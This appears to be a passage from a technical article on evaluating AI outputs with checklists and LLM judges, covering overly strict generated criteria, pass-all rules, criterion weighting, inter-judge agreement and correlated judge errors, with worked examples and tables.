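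The pass rate for correct reports was 95.8% with six hand-written checks and 4.2% with twelve generated ones. Every flawed report failed under both checklists. The choice of judge hardly mattered. Across three Claude models, correct reports passed at a rate of 95.8% to 100% with the hand-written checks and 0% to 4.2% with the generated ones.

Most of the failures came from checks on things the task didn't require, such as whether the report recommends disabling anonymous access. Checklist length adds to the problem under a pass-all rule, because each extra check can fail a few more correct reports, but it was not the main cause. Even with only the four most important generated checks, just 20.8% of correct reports passed.

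The comparison favours the hand-written checks, because their author knew which flaws to expect. When a report left out a real weakness that the author hadn't planned for, those checks never caught it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the criteria can change a pass rate than of how well people write criteria.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect on RAGTruth, where people had labelled whether responses were faithful to a source text:

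| Method | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three general checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten general checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One of the ten checks ruled out any conclusion that the source didn't directly support. It failed about half of the faithful answers to questions, because the annotators had accepted light inference. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, 75.0% of the faithful responses passed, so much of the strictness came from the rule that a response must pass every check.

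Asgari and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among several contributors, to find out which checks cause wrong failures. If the checks are added one at a time in random order, a report fails at the first one it doesn't meet. When a report fails three checks, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets a third of the blame. When a correct report fails only one check, that check gets all the blame, and deleting it would let the report pass. A weighted sum doesn't need this calculation because a failed criterion always lowers the score by its own share of the weight.

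In a second set with 36 correct reports, the hand-written checks wrongly failed one report and a generated draft of the checks failed 34. Letting reports fail one check raised the draft's pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%. The rate stayed at 5.6% after a model reviewed its own checks three times. When the model instead saw 36 reports with pass or fail labels, one revision raised the rate to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

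### When strictness changes the ranking

A checklist that is too strict lowers the scores, but adding up the criteria each response meets may still rank the responses correctly. Suppose a checklist has *n* useful criteria and somebody adds *m* that every response fails. Each unweighted score is then multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *m*). If *n* and *m* are both six, scores of 1.00 and 0.67 become 0.50 and 0.33. The order is the same, although both responses would now miss a pass mark of 0.60. If a response had to meet every criterion to score above 0, both would get 0 and the ranking would be lost.

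The ranking can change if some responses meet the added criteria. A correct report that meets only the six useful criteria scores 6/12, while a flawed report that meets five of them and three that require extra advice scores 8/12.

Adding criteria that no model meets can still change how models rank. Suppose model X scores 1.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and model Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. X leads on average, by 0.75 to 0.70. If extra criteria double the length of the first prompt's checklist and both models fail them all, their scores on that prompt fall to 0.5 and 0.3, and Y leads by 0.55 to 0.50.

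A strict judge can have much the same effect as a strict checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three research agents on 65 questions. Gemini's scores were about 0.10 higher on average, but both judges ranked the agents in the same order overall. The gap was 0.15 for OpenAI's agent and only 0.04 for xAI's, so the rankings might have differed if the agents' scores had been closer. On individual questions, the judges agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65, compared with about 11 expected by chance if there were no ties.

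### What a wrong verdict costs

The checklists in that comparison have weights from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding. This makes it possible to see whether the judges agreed more on the criteria that count most:

| Weight | Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The two judges agreed least on the minor criteria, and no more on core findings than on supporting points. For the top-ranked agent, kappa on the core findings was only 0.314. The judges gave opposite verdicts on nearly one in five core findings, and in each of those cases one of them must be wrong.

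The rice checklist, with its weights of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, shows how one error on a heavy criterion can reverse a ranking. Suppose response C gives the correct answer, cites a source, states its uncertainty and is short. Response D gives the correct answer and cites a source but meets none of the other criteria. C is clearly better, but the judge wrongly decides that C's answer is incorrect:

| Scoring | Response C | Response D |
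|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, correct verdicts | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights, one wrong verdict | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Unequal weights, correct verdicts | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Unequal weights, one wrong verdict | 0.40 | 0.70 |

C still wins with equal weights despite the mistake, but with unequal weights it loses half the total and D wins. A wrong verdict on the friendly close would matter less with unequal weights, lowering the score by 0.10 instead of 0.20. Unequal weights therefore work best when the judge is reliable on the heavily weighted criteria.

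If errors are independent and equally common on all criteria, unequal weights multiply the typical error in the score by √(1 + *V*²), where *V* is the relative spread of the weights. This increases the error by 26% for the rice weights but only 7% for the research checklists, where *V* is about 0.37. Useful weights could easily make up for that 7%.

Good LLM judges now make about as many errors as individual people do, at least on clearly worded criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 judges with human labels on 2,458 verdicts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. On research reports, the best judge reached 94.7% and human annotators reached 94.5%. On long records of coding agents' work, the best judge reached 89.4% and the annotators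 90.5%.

Disagreement between judges can help locate their errors. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges were right on 96.6% of the instruction-following criteria on which they all agreed, but that the majority was right on only 69.5% of those on which they disagreed.

But judges can also agree on the same wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examines two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch took each model's 84 most confident errors from seven datasets that mostly use graded scales. They then checked how often three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer:

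| Decision model | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% and 79.8% of the errors. Combining several judges' verdicts was no more accurate than using the best judge alone. Some of these errors may be doubtful labels, because the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several raters. The overlap was smaller on HealthBench's yes/no criteria, where the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

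Errors that judges share are hard to correct with weights, because even URW can't detect a verdict that is confidently wrong. A second judge may well give the same wrong verdict, so finding these errors requires people to check some of the verdicts that the judges agree on, starting with the most heavily weighted criteria.
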